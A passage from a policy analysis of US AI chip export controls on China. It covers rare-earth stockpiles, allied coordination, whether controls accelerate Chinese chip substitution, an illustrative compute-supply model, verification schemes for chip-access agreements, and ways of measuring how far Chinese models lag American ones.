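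The truce also has a less visible drawback. To avoid friction with Beijing, the administration put off blacklisting firms such as DeepSeek and CXMT, which it could do without announcing a concession. Those firms could then keep buying goods that a listing would have covered.

If a government does bargain, it should offer measures that it can reverse without lasting harm. It can put a tariff back a year later with little permanent loss. It can also end a compute lease, although China keeps any models trained in the meantime. But it can't recall chips or lithography machines that it has let China buy. The Affiliates Rule falls in between, because BIS can restore it in a day but can't recover what unlisted subsidiaries bought while it was suspended.

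### Preparations before a new control

#### Stockpiles

Stockpiling rare earths would cost little compared with the damage from running out. The United States imported about $170 million of rare-earth compounds and metals in 2024, according to the Geological Survey, so two years of imports would have cost about $340 million at that year's prices. In February 2026 Trump announced a $12 billion reserve for many critical minerals. Supply is therefore a bigger obstacle than money. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that China was limiting export approvals to keep foreign companies from building up stocks.

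The reserve also has to hold the right products. A carmaker can't use dysprosium oxide, because it needs finished magnets of a particular shape, and few American factories make them. Officials should decide in advance who gets the stock in a shortage. If weapons makers account for a tenth of the country's use of a metal, a reserve equal to one year of national use would last them ten years, but only if the government gave none of it to anyone else.

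#### Other suppliers

MP Materials' Mountain Pass mine in California produces more than 10% of the world's rare earths. Kok reports that the Pentagon became the company's largest shareholder in July 2025, and that the US government took a 10% stake in USA Rare Earth in January 2026 as part of a $1.6 billion investment. USA Rare Earth planned to start making magnets in Oklahoma by the end of 2026 and to open a mine in Texas in 2028. If China cut off supplies in January 2027, stocks would have to last at least a year until the Texas mine opened, and longer while the mine increased production.

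New suppliers need protection from low prices as well as money to build. China could bankrupt them by lowering its prices for a year or two. The previous owner of MP Materials' Mountain Pass mine went bankrupt in 2015 after rare-earth prices collapsed. The Pentagon has therefore guaranteed MP Materials a ten-year minimum price for its main magnet metals. Taxpayers pay the difference when the market price is lower, but they would pay more to secure supplies in an emergency.

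China has already targeted this effort by including MP Materials and USA Rare Earth among the ten firms it restricted in June 2026. Shanghai Metals Market's *China Hits Back* predicts little effect on China's magnet exports but warns of higher costs and delays for American projects. Companies building new plants should buy any Chinese processing equipment they need before Washington announces its next control.

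#### Agreed responses with allies

China can punish an ally for an American policy, as it did with Nexperia, or offer licences to one country and refuse them to another. Allies could resist better if they agreed beforehand to share stocks and respond together. For example, they could promise that all of them would stop servicing chipmaking machines in China's advanced factories if China cut off magnets to the Netherlands over ASML. Since 2023, the European Union has had a legal power to retaliate against economic coercion, but it has never used it.

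Such promises are hard to keep. Japan would have to give up Tokyo Electron's service income because of a dispute over a Dutch company, and it would want proof that the United States wouldn't make a separate deal with China. The 2025 truce gives Japan reason to worry about this. Sharing stocks is a more realistic first step because each country would give up less, and it would help even if the joint response failed.

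#### Timing and announcement

The Affiliates Rule was poorly timed. It came out two weeks after trade talks in Madrid, where American and Chinese officials had reported progress, and it took effect at once, while American manufacturers had only small stocks of magnets. It still makes sense for most controls to take effect immediately, because warning lets Chinese buyers stockpile, as they did with memory chips. The United States therefore has to prepare for retaliation before it gives any public sign of a new rule.

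Once the rule is published, officials should explain its purpose, what would lead them to change it, and whether it is negotiable. In November 2026, the Commerce Department instead attributed its own rule to other agencies, which gave Beijing good reason to look for officials who might reverse it.

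## Using the levers without speeding up competition

China can respond to an American restriction by building a replacement rather than retaliating. Critics say this makes the controls self-defeating. They argue that restrictions lead China to invest more in its own chips, push its engineers to use less compute, help its open-weight models spread abroad, and give both governments a reason to drop safety rules that slow their developers down. Some of these claims have much better support than others.

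### More money for Chinese chips

Before 2022, Chinese AI companies mostly bought Nvidia's chips because they were better, whatever Beijing preferred. *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the controls won over Chinese organisations that had been less committed to replacing American technology. Tech Policy Press' *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* argues that the controls convinced Chinese firms they had to become self-sufficient. Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Turn to Domestic Suppliers Amid Tighter US Export Controls* reports that after BIS tightened its rules again in November 2026, Chinese AI chip designers were forming partnerships with domestic suppliers and developing key technologies themselves.

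The usual reply is that Beijing had already decided to replace foreign chips before the 2022 export controls. The Congressional Research Service dates China's national semiconductor policy to 2014. China's first national chip fund raised about 139 billion yuan that year, and its second raised about 204 billion in 2019, 47% more. The third raised 344 billion in May 2024, 69% more than the second. Funding was already growing fast before 2022, and it grew faster afterward. But the 2019 fund came after Washington had begun restricting Huawei, so these figures don't allow a clean comparison of funding growth with and without U.S. restrictions.

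This reply is more convincing about the government than about companies. Ministries can pay for factories, but chips and their software improve mostly when demanding customers use them and report faults, and the controls gave Huawei more of those customers.

One common figure, the domestic share of China's AI chip market, exaggerates growth in Chinese production because it also rises when imports fall. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* cites a forecast that Chinese suppliers would have 50% of this market in 2026. A country that makes 10 chips and imports 100 has a domestic share of 9%. If imports drop to 10, the share rises to 50%, even though the country still makes only 10 chips.

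Selling to China can also build up Chinese rivals. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* gives the example of Tesla, which helped Chinese suppliers of electric-car parts grow and improve. Those suppliers now serve Tesla's competitors, where most of its early Chinese employees reportedly work. Chinese suppliers learn less from Nvidia, though, because its chips come from Taiwan, while Tesla builds cars in China.

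Extra money also can't buy everything that China lacks. In February 2025 Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told Xi that a network of more than 2,000 companies would make China over 70% self-sufficient in semiconductors by 2028. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy group, told The Cipher Brief that this was "not credible" for the most advanced chips, because China can't build the machines. AEI's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), however, judges that China's older lithography machines can almost certainly print millions of high-end logic dies in 2026. Memory would still limit Huawei. The disagreement matters because extra investment speeds up production only as far as machines and memory allow.

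### Learning to use less compute

Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues found in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) that Chinese AI research shifted after the 2022 controls towards methods that save compute, such as compressing finished models and retraining only a small part of a model to adapt it. The best-known case is DeepSeek's work on the H800, a chip with deliberately slowed connections.

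The timing fits the critics' argument but doesn't prove that the controls caused the shift, because developers everywhere were saving compute. Jin and colleagues cite a Stanford estimate that the cost of running a system as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. American companies contributed to that fall even though no export rule forced them to.

Efficiency gains also close less of the compute gap than critics suggest. Suppose an American developer has eight times as much compute as a Chinese developer, and the Chinese developer then finds a way to train equally good models with half the compute. As long as the method stays secret, the effective gap is four to one. If the Chinese developer publishes the method, as DeepSeek usually does, the American developer can adopt it and restore the eight-to-one gap. James Sanders of CNAS expects China to remain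 a "fast follower" if the United States keeps its lead in compute.

But in the example, publication lets both developers train better models with the chips they already have. If controls do cause some of these discoveries, they speed up AI development in both countries, even when they don't change who is ahead. That should concern anyone who supports the controls as a way to gain time for safety work.

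### The spread of open-weight models

Chinese companies have released many of their best models for anyone to download. Alibaba alone released more than 100 from its Qwen 2.5 family in 2024. Jin and colleagues looked for a link between American policy and activity on GitHub, where programmers share code. They counted "forks", the copies programmers make of a project to work on it. Around major US policy events, weekly forks of language-model projects rose by 0.143 per project among Chinese developers and by 0.012 among American ones.

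The Chinese increase was about twelve times as large, but it amounts to only one extra fork per project every seven weeks. It is also only correlated with the chip controls. Both governments had policies favouring open-source AI before the controls, and China's go back at least to 2015. Companies also have commercial reasons to release open models. Meta gave away its Llama models without facing any chip restrictions, and a latecomer can use free models to win users from established rivals.

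A chip shortage gives Chinese companies another plausible reason to publish their models. A company without enough chips to serve customers around the world can let foreign cloud companies run its published model, which can then become popular abroad. A member of the congressional US-China commission told The Cipher Brief that 17 of the top 20 models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, were Chinese.

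Washington can't reverse this by tightening chip controls. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) points out that they may slow the training of later models but can't stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing one it has already trained. Loosening the controls might not reverse it either, since the commercial reasons would remain. American companies could compete by releasing good open-weight models, but that would also help Chinese developers and anyone who wanted to misuse the models.

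### Cutting safety rules to move faster

*Mutually Assured Deregulation*, by the law professor Gilad Abiri (2025), uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race. It gives several American examples. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. Supporters warned that the country would otherwise lose to China, but the measure did not become law. OpenAI, in its advice to the government on AI policy, described the Chinese Communist Party as "determined to overtake us by 2030".

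These examples show politicians and companies citing the rivalry to argue against regulation, but they are much weaker evidence that chip controls cause deregulation. The Biden administration tightened the controls in October 2023, the same month it ordered developers to report their largest training runs and the results of safety tests. The Trump administration revoked that order in January 2025 and abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule four months later. In both cases, the administration tightened or loosened chip controls and safety rules together, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the critics were right.

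The evidence about China is more limited. Beijing softened its 2023 rules on generative AI between the draft and the final version, less than a year after the first chip controls. But Chinese companies had complained about the draft and the economy was weak, and either of these could explain the change rather than the chip controls.

Controls may instead speed up competition through the way officials justify them. Officials who say that America must win a race will find it harder to defend any rule that slows American companies. Abiri thinks giving up such rules gains little anyway, because leads are short. He cites a performance gap between American and Chinese models that shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months.

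### An illustrative model of denial and imports

If all of the critics' evidence on investment is right, denying chips to China makes its own chip production grow faster. Whether denial is then a mistake depends on how much faster production grows and when the compute matters most. The following model illustrates this with invented numbers.

If the United States allows imports, China gets 100 units of compute a year, plus domestic output that starts at 10 and grows by 50% a year. If the United States denies them, China gets only its domestic output, which grows by 80% a year because investment and customers shift to Chinese chips. Counting the first year as year 0, the supply in year *t* is:

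With imports: 100 + 10 × 1.5<sup>t</sup>

Under denial: 10 × 1.8<sup>t</sup>

| Year | Annual supply with imports | Annual supply under denial | Total so far with imports | Total so far under denial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 110 | 10 | 110 | 10 |
| 1 | 115 | 18 | 225 | 28 |
| 2 | 123 | 32 | 348 | 60 |
| 3 | 134 | 58 | 481 | 119 |
| 4 | 151 | 105 | 632 | 224 |
| 5 | 176 | 189 | 808 | 413 |
| 6 | 214 | 340 | 1,022 | 753 |
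| 7 | 271 | 612 | 1,293 | 1,365 |

Denying China imported AI chips reduces the compute it gets each year until year 5, when its annual supply becomes larger than it would have been with imports. Its cumulative supply is larger from year 7.

#### Changing the growth rates

The answer is sensitive to numbers that nobody knows well:

| Change to the model | Annual supply larger under denial from | Cumulative supply larger under denial from |
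|---|---|---|
| None | Year 5 | Year 7 |
| Output under denial grows 100% a year | Year 4 | Year 6 |
| Output under denial grows 60% a year | Year 8 | Year 10 |
| Output under denial grows 50% a year, the same as with imports | Never | Never |
| Imports grow 30% a year as chips improve | Year 8 | Year 10 |
| Imports are only 10 units a year | Year 3 | Year 4 |

The case with 10 units of imports is probably closest to American policy in 2026. The chips that Washington approved for sale would provide about as much compute as Epoch AI expected Huawei to make that year, if most of them were H200s. A supply this small is the easiest for China to replace by expanding its own production, but denying it should also affect investment the least. Beijing was already keeping most of those chips out to protect Chinese suppliers, so a ban might have changed those suppliers' growth very little.

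Domestic output could grow much faster than 80% a year. Epoch AI's figures imply that Huawei's output of chips with Chinese HBM will nearly triple each year between 2026 and 2028, from a very low base. At such rates, even slightly faster growth could soon make up for the lost imports. For example, if domestic output grew by 170% a year with imports and 190% without them, China's annual supply would be larger without imports from year 4, and its cumulative supply from year 5.

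Controls on chipmaking machines and memory can change this result more than the chip policy can. If a shortage of machines held Chinese growth to 50% regardless of what Washington sold, denying China American chips would leave it with 100 units less every year. Denying China chips while selling it the machines to make them would be the worst combination for limiting its compute in the long run, because Chinese firms would have a reason to replace American chips and the means to do so.

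#### When the decisive years fall

If year 0 is 2027 and AI changes the balance of power by the end of 2029, denial cuts China's total supply over those three years from 348 units to 60. If the decisive year is 2034, denial more than doubles China's supply that year, from 271 units to 612.

This is the main reason informed people disagree about the controls, and it partly explains the disagreement between Anthropic and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. ICLE's *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors* also describes the debate as one about timelines and predictions.

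Rhodium Group's forecasts of the gap in compute between the United States and Chinese firms allow a rough check on the model:

| Policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 if Chinese chip production grows slowly | Gap in 2030 if it grows fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser: Chinese firms rent from American cloud companies | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

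For any given growth in Chinese production, strict enforcement leaves China further behind in 2030. But if enforcement caused fast growth and the looser policy would have led to slow growth, the gap would be fivefold under either policy. So even if the critics are completely right about substitution, enforcement would only lose its advantage by 2030, after several years in which China had much less compute.

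The United States could also sell China chips first and cut it off later. In the model, if sales ran through years 0 to 3 and then stopped, China would get 367 units in years 4 to 6, compared with 634 under continuous denial and 541 with continuous imports. This is the best version of Huang's case for keeping China dependent. However, China would keep the 481 units it acquired in the first four years, so by year 6 it would still have more total compute than under continuous denial. The plan also requires Washington to know when the decisive years will begin and Beijing not to expect a cut-off, but Beijing almost certainly expects one after the reversals of 2025 and 2026.

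### The security dilemma

In 1950, the political scientist John Herz coined the term "security dilemma" for a common problem between rival states. One state acts to protect itself, the other sees a threat and responds, and both end up less safe, even if neither meant any harm. Robert Jervis later argued that the problem is worst when states can't tell defensive measures from offensive ones.

Chip controls meant for defence are hard to tell apart from controls meant to hold China back. An H200 chip can train a shopping assistant or a weapons-design model, so a rule that keeps it from the Chinese army also keeps it from Chinese retailers. American officials have encouraged the more threatening interpretation. Steinfeld (2025) quotes a September 2022 speech in which Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, said controls could "impose costs on adversaries and, over time, degrade their battlefield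 capabilities". The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes the controls that followed as an effort to undermine China's entire advanced chipmaking industry. China's measures can look just as hostile to Washington, since every step towards self-sufficiency reduces American influence, and Beijing has used its rare-earth controls to retaliate.

If this account is right, some of China's investment is a defensive reaction that American restraint could reduce. But it applies only if both governments mainly want security. If China intends to lead in AI whatever the United States does, restraint will give it more chips without reducing its investment.

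The H200 sales were a rough test of whether concessions calm the competition. Beijing responded to looser American rules by limiting imports, which suggests that concessions don't. Yet AI Central argues that each American reversal had taught Chinese planners that Washington could withdraw its chips at any time. On that view, the concession failed because Beijing didn't expect it to last. Washington has not offered a concession that a president couldn't easily withdraw, which would be a better test.

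#### The case for a clear lead

Others think the danger comes from a close race, and that a clear lead would reduce it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told ChinaTalk that export controls could give the United States a lead over China. If the lead were two years, he said, the United States might spend six months of it making its systems safe, though he added that the plan might not work.

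The benefit depends on how big the lead is. Even if DeepSeek fell nine months behind, the most its researchers reportedly expect, a six-month American pause would leave only three months of the lead. Controls would have to widen the gap a lot to allow much caution.

A lead over China also doesn't make American companies more careful, because they still compete with one another. OpenAI gains little by waiting six months if Google doesn't. The government would have to require a pause, or the companies would have to agree to one, and export rules don't bring about either.

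A widening gap may alarm Chinese leaders more than a narrow one. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* describes a belief among strategic planners that the first country to build artificial general intelligence, a system that can do most intellectual work as well as people, will dominate for a century. If Chinese leaders share that belief, falling further behind gives them more reason to take risks. A U.S. lead therefore works best if the United States also gives China some assurance about how it will use that lead.

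### Designs meant to provoke less

Washington could try to give that assurance by changing how it designs its controls:

| Design | How it might reassure Beijing | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow and stable rules | Chinese firms can plan around a known limit | Officials tend to widen the rules |
| Stated aims | Beijing knows where the restrictions should stop | A later administration can change them |
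| Military-only limits | Civilian growth is not the target | Military and civilian users want the same chips |
| Relief for verified conduct | Beijing has a way to end the restriction | Both sides must accept inspection |
| Safety talks kept apart from trade | A tariff dispute needn't stop the talks | Neither side can offer trade concessions for safety |

#### Narrow and stable rules

The Biden administration described its approach as a "small yard" with a "high fence", meaning strict limits on a few technologies. Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence* describes how the limits spread to more technologies. CoCom, the group through which Western countries restricted exports to the Soviet bloc during the Cold War, also added items over time, and *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) finds that longer lists weaken enforcement.

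The United States can restrict AI chips narrowly, because the most advanced ones make up only about one in 400,000 of all chips sold. Restricting chipmaking machines narrowly is harder, because the same lithography machine can make chips for AI or for washing machines. Controls on these machines do the most to slow Chinese growth, but they are also the most likely to look like an attack on China's whole economy.

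Export rules are hard to keep stable, as the reversal over Nvidia's H20 showed. Enforcement can be just as erratic. Rhodium reports that the Commerce Department blacklisted Megaspeed on November 23, 2026, after months of delay and a public scandal. Congress could make the rules more stable by writing them into law, but fixing a serious gap would then take longer.

American companies would also benefit because they could plan their research around a market of known size. Lawfare cites Federal Reserve research finding that chip controls cut American firms' market value by more than $150 billion. It proposes government support for industry alongside stricter controls. That support would also make the controls less dependent on how much Nvidia can sell in China.

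#### Stated aims and military limits

A government can state its aim as a condition. On November 29, 2026, the White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett said Washington would tighten controls if it confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China (Tao, 2026, *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*). Washington has not said as clearly what would lead it to ease them.

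Limiting only military use would be the least threatening aim but the hardest to enforce, for the same reasons that it is difficult to check how Alibaba uses its chips. The two governments could instead limit what their armed forces do with AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said after the Shenzhen summit that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Such a promise would not require either country to give up chips, but it is almost impossible for the other side to check, and "involved" could mean anything from making the decision to pressing a button.

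#### Safety talks kept apart from trade

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for dealing with AI incidents. They handle trade through a separate body, the Board of Trade, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The separation is meant to keep a chip dispute from ending AI safety talks. In July 2024 China suspended nuclear arms-control talks over a separate dispute, about American weapons sales to Taiwan.

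The November chip rule didn't stop Trump and Xi from agreeing on basic AI safety measures in Shenzhen, but they have so far agreed on little about what should come next. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) shows how far apart they remain in public.

An incident channel is worth having even if the two governments agree on nothing else. If an AI system built in one country began attacking computers in the other, officials would need to find out quickly whether anyone had ordered it. But keeping AI talks separate from chip negotiations gives up the incentive that chips could provide. Anyone who wants China to accept binding limits on AI has to decide whether to make chips part of the negotiation.

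### Trading chip access for verified limits

The most developed proposal takes nuclear agreements as its model. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries may not export nuclear material to states that lack international safeguards. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a similar "Secure Chips Agreement". An international agency would set safety and security standards for the largest AI projects and check whether countries met them. Only countries that did could import advanced chips in large quantities.

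He would build it in stages. Chipmakers and large buyers would first record every advanced chip in a registry, starting with reports from six companies. Auditors would then check the records at random, and manufacturers would add security features to new chips. Members would withhold chips from countries outside the agreement only in the final stage.

Chips suit this kind of agreement better than most goods. They go out of date within a few years, so a country that broke the agreement couldn't rely on its stockpile for long. They also come from few companies. Belfield notes that between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the nuclear-related goods that exporters control, whereas many steps in making an AI chip depend on one to three.

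#### What inspectors could check

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) assesses what one government could confirm about another's AI work. Inspectors could start counting chips in declared data centres immediately. Verifying what those chips are doing is much harder, and most methods for doing so need years of development.

One way to verify a limit on training is to account for how chips spend their time. Suppose a country agrees not to train any model with more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations without notice. A data centre with 10,000 H200s has 21.6 million chip-hours in 90 days. At 40% of the H200's peak 16-bit speed, a training run that reached the limit would take about 7 million. To rule out such a run, the operator would have to prove what the chips were doing for at least 14.6 million chip-hours, about two-thirds of the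 total. If it could train with 8-bit numbers at twice the speed, it would have to account for about 84%.

An operator could also split the training among several sites. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors might therefore have to monitor even fairly small data centres, with perhaps 5,000 chips.

A simpler option is to sell China chips that are poorly suited to training. Manufacturers could seal them in groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones outside. The groups could run trained models but couldn't efficiently join a large training run. Scher and Thiergart consider this feasible with minor changes to existing technology, if inspectors can visit and monitor the site. China would get chips for its shops and hospitals, while the United States would keep most of its advantage in training. But running models also supports military and intelligence work,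 and developers increasingly use it to produce training data.

#### The objections

Belfield raises several problems with his own proposal. Countries would have more reason to smuggle chips or make their own, and many would resent a division between countries allowed to have powerful AI and those that aren't, as they do with nuclear weapons. He thinks the first version would probably include only American allies. China would then face the same restriction as it does now, but would have a stated way to end it.

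China might refuse to let foreign inspectors into its data centres, and it would certainly ask to inspect American ones. OpenAI and Google would have to open their most valuable sites to people they suspect of espionage. Inspectors could limit the risk by checking only chip counts and usage records, but those checks would provide weaker evidence of compliance.

If China stopped cooperating, it would still have the chips. Belfield describes chips that stop working unless the supplier regularly renews an electronic certificate, so the supplier could switch them off. Beijing already worries that Nvidia can track the chips it sells, and it would be even less willing to depend on chips that Washington could disable.

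The training limit would also need regular revision, because better methods let developers build the same model with less compute. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), a proposal to let governments halt dangerous training runs worldwide, suggests a regular expert panel to lower the limit as methods improve. China and the United States would then have to agree on the panel's members and accept its decisions.

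Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues against relying on chips at all, because developers and smugglers will get around any single control. It favours several layers of rules, including limits on access to deployed models.

The offer also becomes less valuable to China over time. In the illustrative model, imports provide 91% of China's supply in year 0 but only 37% in year 7. The United States would get the best terms by offering chips now, while China is short of them, but most of the inspection methods aren't ready.

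#### A smaller first step

H200s would make a poor opening offer because Beijing has been rejecting most of them, but Chinese companies clearly want to rent chips abroad. Tencent and Alibaba have warned of delays since the November rule, according to Kok and colleagues, and data centres that already serve large Chinese customers will soon need American licences.

BIS could grant some of those licences on condition that the operator records how its Chinese customers use the chips, and that the customers run agreed safety tests before releasing a model. Because the chips would stay in Malaysia or Japan, BIS could end the arrangement without recovering them. Inspectors would also need permission from a government friendlier than China's. The arrangement would give both sides practice with methods such as chip-hour accounting while the stakes are fairly low.

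The obvious drawback is that Chinese developers would regain some of the compute that the rule took away. Anyone who expects the decisive years to come before 2030 should want a very small trial, or none. Beijing might also forbid its companies to take part because the records would show Washington how they train their models. To make the trial acceptable to Beijing, BIS could let an auditor from the host country keep the detailed records and tell it only whether each customer had stayed within its limit.

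## Checking whether the restrictions work and when to change them

On most broad tests, the best Chinese AI models of 2026 were about four to eight months behind the best American ones. This gap could mean the controls are working, if it would otherwise have closed, or failing, if a country with so few advanced chips should be years behind. Nobody can settle this directly, because it's impossible to observe how Chinese models would have developed if China had kept its access to American chips after 2022.

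### Why success is hard to judge

Other countries are a poor substitute for that missing comparison because the quality of their models depends on more than access to chips. European developers can buy any chip Nvidia sells and still haven't matched the best Chinese models.

Stockpiles and leaks delay the effects of restrictions. A control can look useless for two years while Chinese firms use up what they bought in advance, as they did with foreign HBM, and officials may loosen it just before it starts to limit those firms.

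Several policies also changed at almost the same time. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes a crackdown on smuggling about a year ago, tougher policing of distillation since September 2026 and limits on rented chips since November. If Chinese models fall further behind in 2027, analysts will struggle to tell which change was responsible. Beijing's choices matter too, because it seems willing to accept shortages to help its own chipmakers, as Lohn testified in April.

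Controls can also limit how many people use a model without making the model worse. A developer short of chips can save them for one big training run and let customers wait. In February 2025, DeepSeek stopped selling credit to developers for almost three weeks because it lacked server capacity, but its benchmark scores didn't change.

An evaluator therefore needs several measures:

| Measure | Latest value | What else affects it |
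|---|---|---|
| Lag of the best Chinese models | About 4 to 8 months on broad tests in 2026 | Distillation, the choice of tests, unreleased American models |
| Compute used for training | Perhaps 1.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> calculations for Kimi K3 | Better methods, and research that the figure leaves out |
| Prices and limits on use | H200 servers in China up threefold in a year | Demand, memory prices, Beijing's import limits |
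| Developers' statements | Moonshot fears a year or more between big releases, up from six months | Reasons to exaggerate or hide a shortage |

### How far behind Chinese models are

To measure the lag, testers usually find the first American model that did as well as the Chinese one and count the months between their releases. To combine results from tests of different difficulty, Epoch AI and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre, use item response theory, which estimates each model's ability and each test's difficulty together. On CAISI's scale, 400 extra points of ability multiply the odds of solving a task by ten, which would raise a 50% chance to 91%.

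CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) followed in July. For Moonshot's Kimi K3, the blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, calculated the lag on two popular indexes, using early results:

| Chinese model | Measured by | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, overall ability | About 8 months |
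| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, overall ability | About 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, cyberattack skills | About 4 months |
| Kimi K3 | scaling01, Epoch AI's index | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| Kimi K3 | scaling01, Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 months |

Kimi K3 is one and a half months behind on the Artificial Analysis index and about five months behind on the other. The Artificial Analysis index gives 58% of its weight to agent tasks and short programming problems, which Kimi K3 does well. The index is a reasonable guide to everyday usefulness but a poor one to general ability. 박 (2026) reports in *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권* that by October a newer version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, ranked fourth on the index, three points behind the best American model.

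Epoch AI has the longest record of the gap between US and Chinese models. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

The size of a lead can depend on whether it is measured in points or in months. Epoch AI found that from January 2026 the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, were on average eight points and four months behind the best closed ones. But Epoch AI estimates that the leading models have been gaining 14 points a year, and at that rate eight points would take almost seven months. The two measures can differ because a sudden American advance immediately widens the gap in points, while the gap in months is still measured from when an American model first reached the Chinese score.

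Policymakers may care more about how long the United States will be the only country with a new ability. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, and Scaling01's trend lines project that Chinese models will not match it until March 2027. This forecast lag of 11 months is about twice the backward-looking figure for Kimi K3.

#### Why small percentage gaps mislead

News reports often give the AI gap between the US and China as a percentage. Caixin Global (2026) cites 2.7% from Stanford's AI Index. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence's figure of 6% for June, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts the gap at around 3% in October.

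Scores bunch together near the top of an easy test, which can hide large differences in error rates. A model that scores 95% makes two and a half times as many mistakes as one that scores 98%. In CAISI's results, for example, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 97.1% on one set of contest mathematics problems. But on a private programming test, which developers could not have trained on, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Opus scored 60.7%.

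#### How distillation affects the lag

The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in November that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. If so, a short lag behind American models is weak evidence that chip controls have failed, because Chinese developers are partly relying on work done with American compute. Chan testified in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (2026) that distillation, or training a model on another model's outputs, gives only limited help and that Chinese laboratories have made genuine innovations.

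Tests of abilities that American companies withhold from ordinary customers can help separate the two. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. The Decoder considers Kimi K3's weak results consistent with the distillation allegations.

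However, Chinese models have been catching up on cyber tests too. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, reports that the British institute found recent open models were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten through most of 2025. Copying publicly available answers probably can't explain all of the narrowing.

Comparing released models can instead make China's lag look too short if American companies are holding back their strongest ones, as Scaling01 suspects they were in mid-2026.

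### Compute, prices and developers' statements

Training compute is closer to what the controls restrict, but companies often don't publish it. For Kimi K3 it is possible to make a rough guess from an earlier model. Kimi K2 had about a trillion parameters, used 32 billion of them for each token, and trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. If K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, uses the same share of them and trained on twice as many tokens:

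6 × 90 billion × 31 trillion ≈ 1.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> calculations

About 5,400 H200s could complete this training run in 90 days at 40% of their peak speed. Outside estimates of the computing used to train xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, are about 30 times higher. Developers also need chips for failed experiments, for producing training data and for serving customers, and a shortage may do more harm to that work than to the final training run. A low figure for training computing can also mean that a developer has found a more efficient method.

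Prices are harder for a company to hide. If the November rule on rented chips is working, advanced chips should become cheaper to rent elsewhere in Asia and more expensive to obtain in China. The early signs are consistent with this. The Business Times reports that the price of renting a B300 fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 in late November, as Asian data centres looked for American clients to replace Chinese ones. Inside China, H200 server prices had already tripled before the rule, so the rule can't have caused that rise.

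Limits on customers are more ambiguous evidence of a chip shortage. In January 2026 Z.AI cut daily sales of its programming subscription to a fifth of their previous level because it couldn't keep up with demand. But Anthropic, which faced no export controls, also introduced weekly usage limits in 2025. Heavy use of Chinese models doesn't show that China has enough chips. According to Parekh, Chinese models led token use in 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many developers' models, but American companies can run Chinese open-weight models on their own chips.

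A laboratory with a late or disappointing model has an obvious reason to blame US restrictions. Statements from listed companies deserve more weight than those from other developers, because misleading investors can be costly. EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026) reports that Tencent said in November its next model would be late, and that Alibaba expected its cloud business to grow more slowly before returning to its previous pace in 2028. The reports of Moonshot's warning and Z.AI's possible delay into 2027 come from unnamed people.

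The evidence so far suggests that the controls have slowed Chinese companies' growth more than they have lowered the quality of their best models. Chan reaches a similar judgement about the near term, and credits efficient methods, smuggling, foreign data centres and distillation with keeping Chinese laboratories close to American ones.

### What DeepSeek's models showed

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which was about as good as OpenAI's o1 on many reasoning tests. A week later Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day. DeepSeek had built R1 on V3, a model whose final training took 2.8 million chip-hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that training cost the widely quoted $5.6 million.

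Many commentators concluded that the controls had failed, or had even forced DeepSeek to become more efficient. In 2026, American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* still concluded, more mildly, that technical adaptation can make up for limited compute. Supporters of the controls replied that DeepSeek had used H800s, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023. Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued at the time that V3 was close to American models seven to ten months older, and that its low cost was roughly in line with the normal fall in prices.

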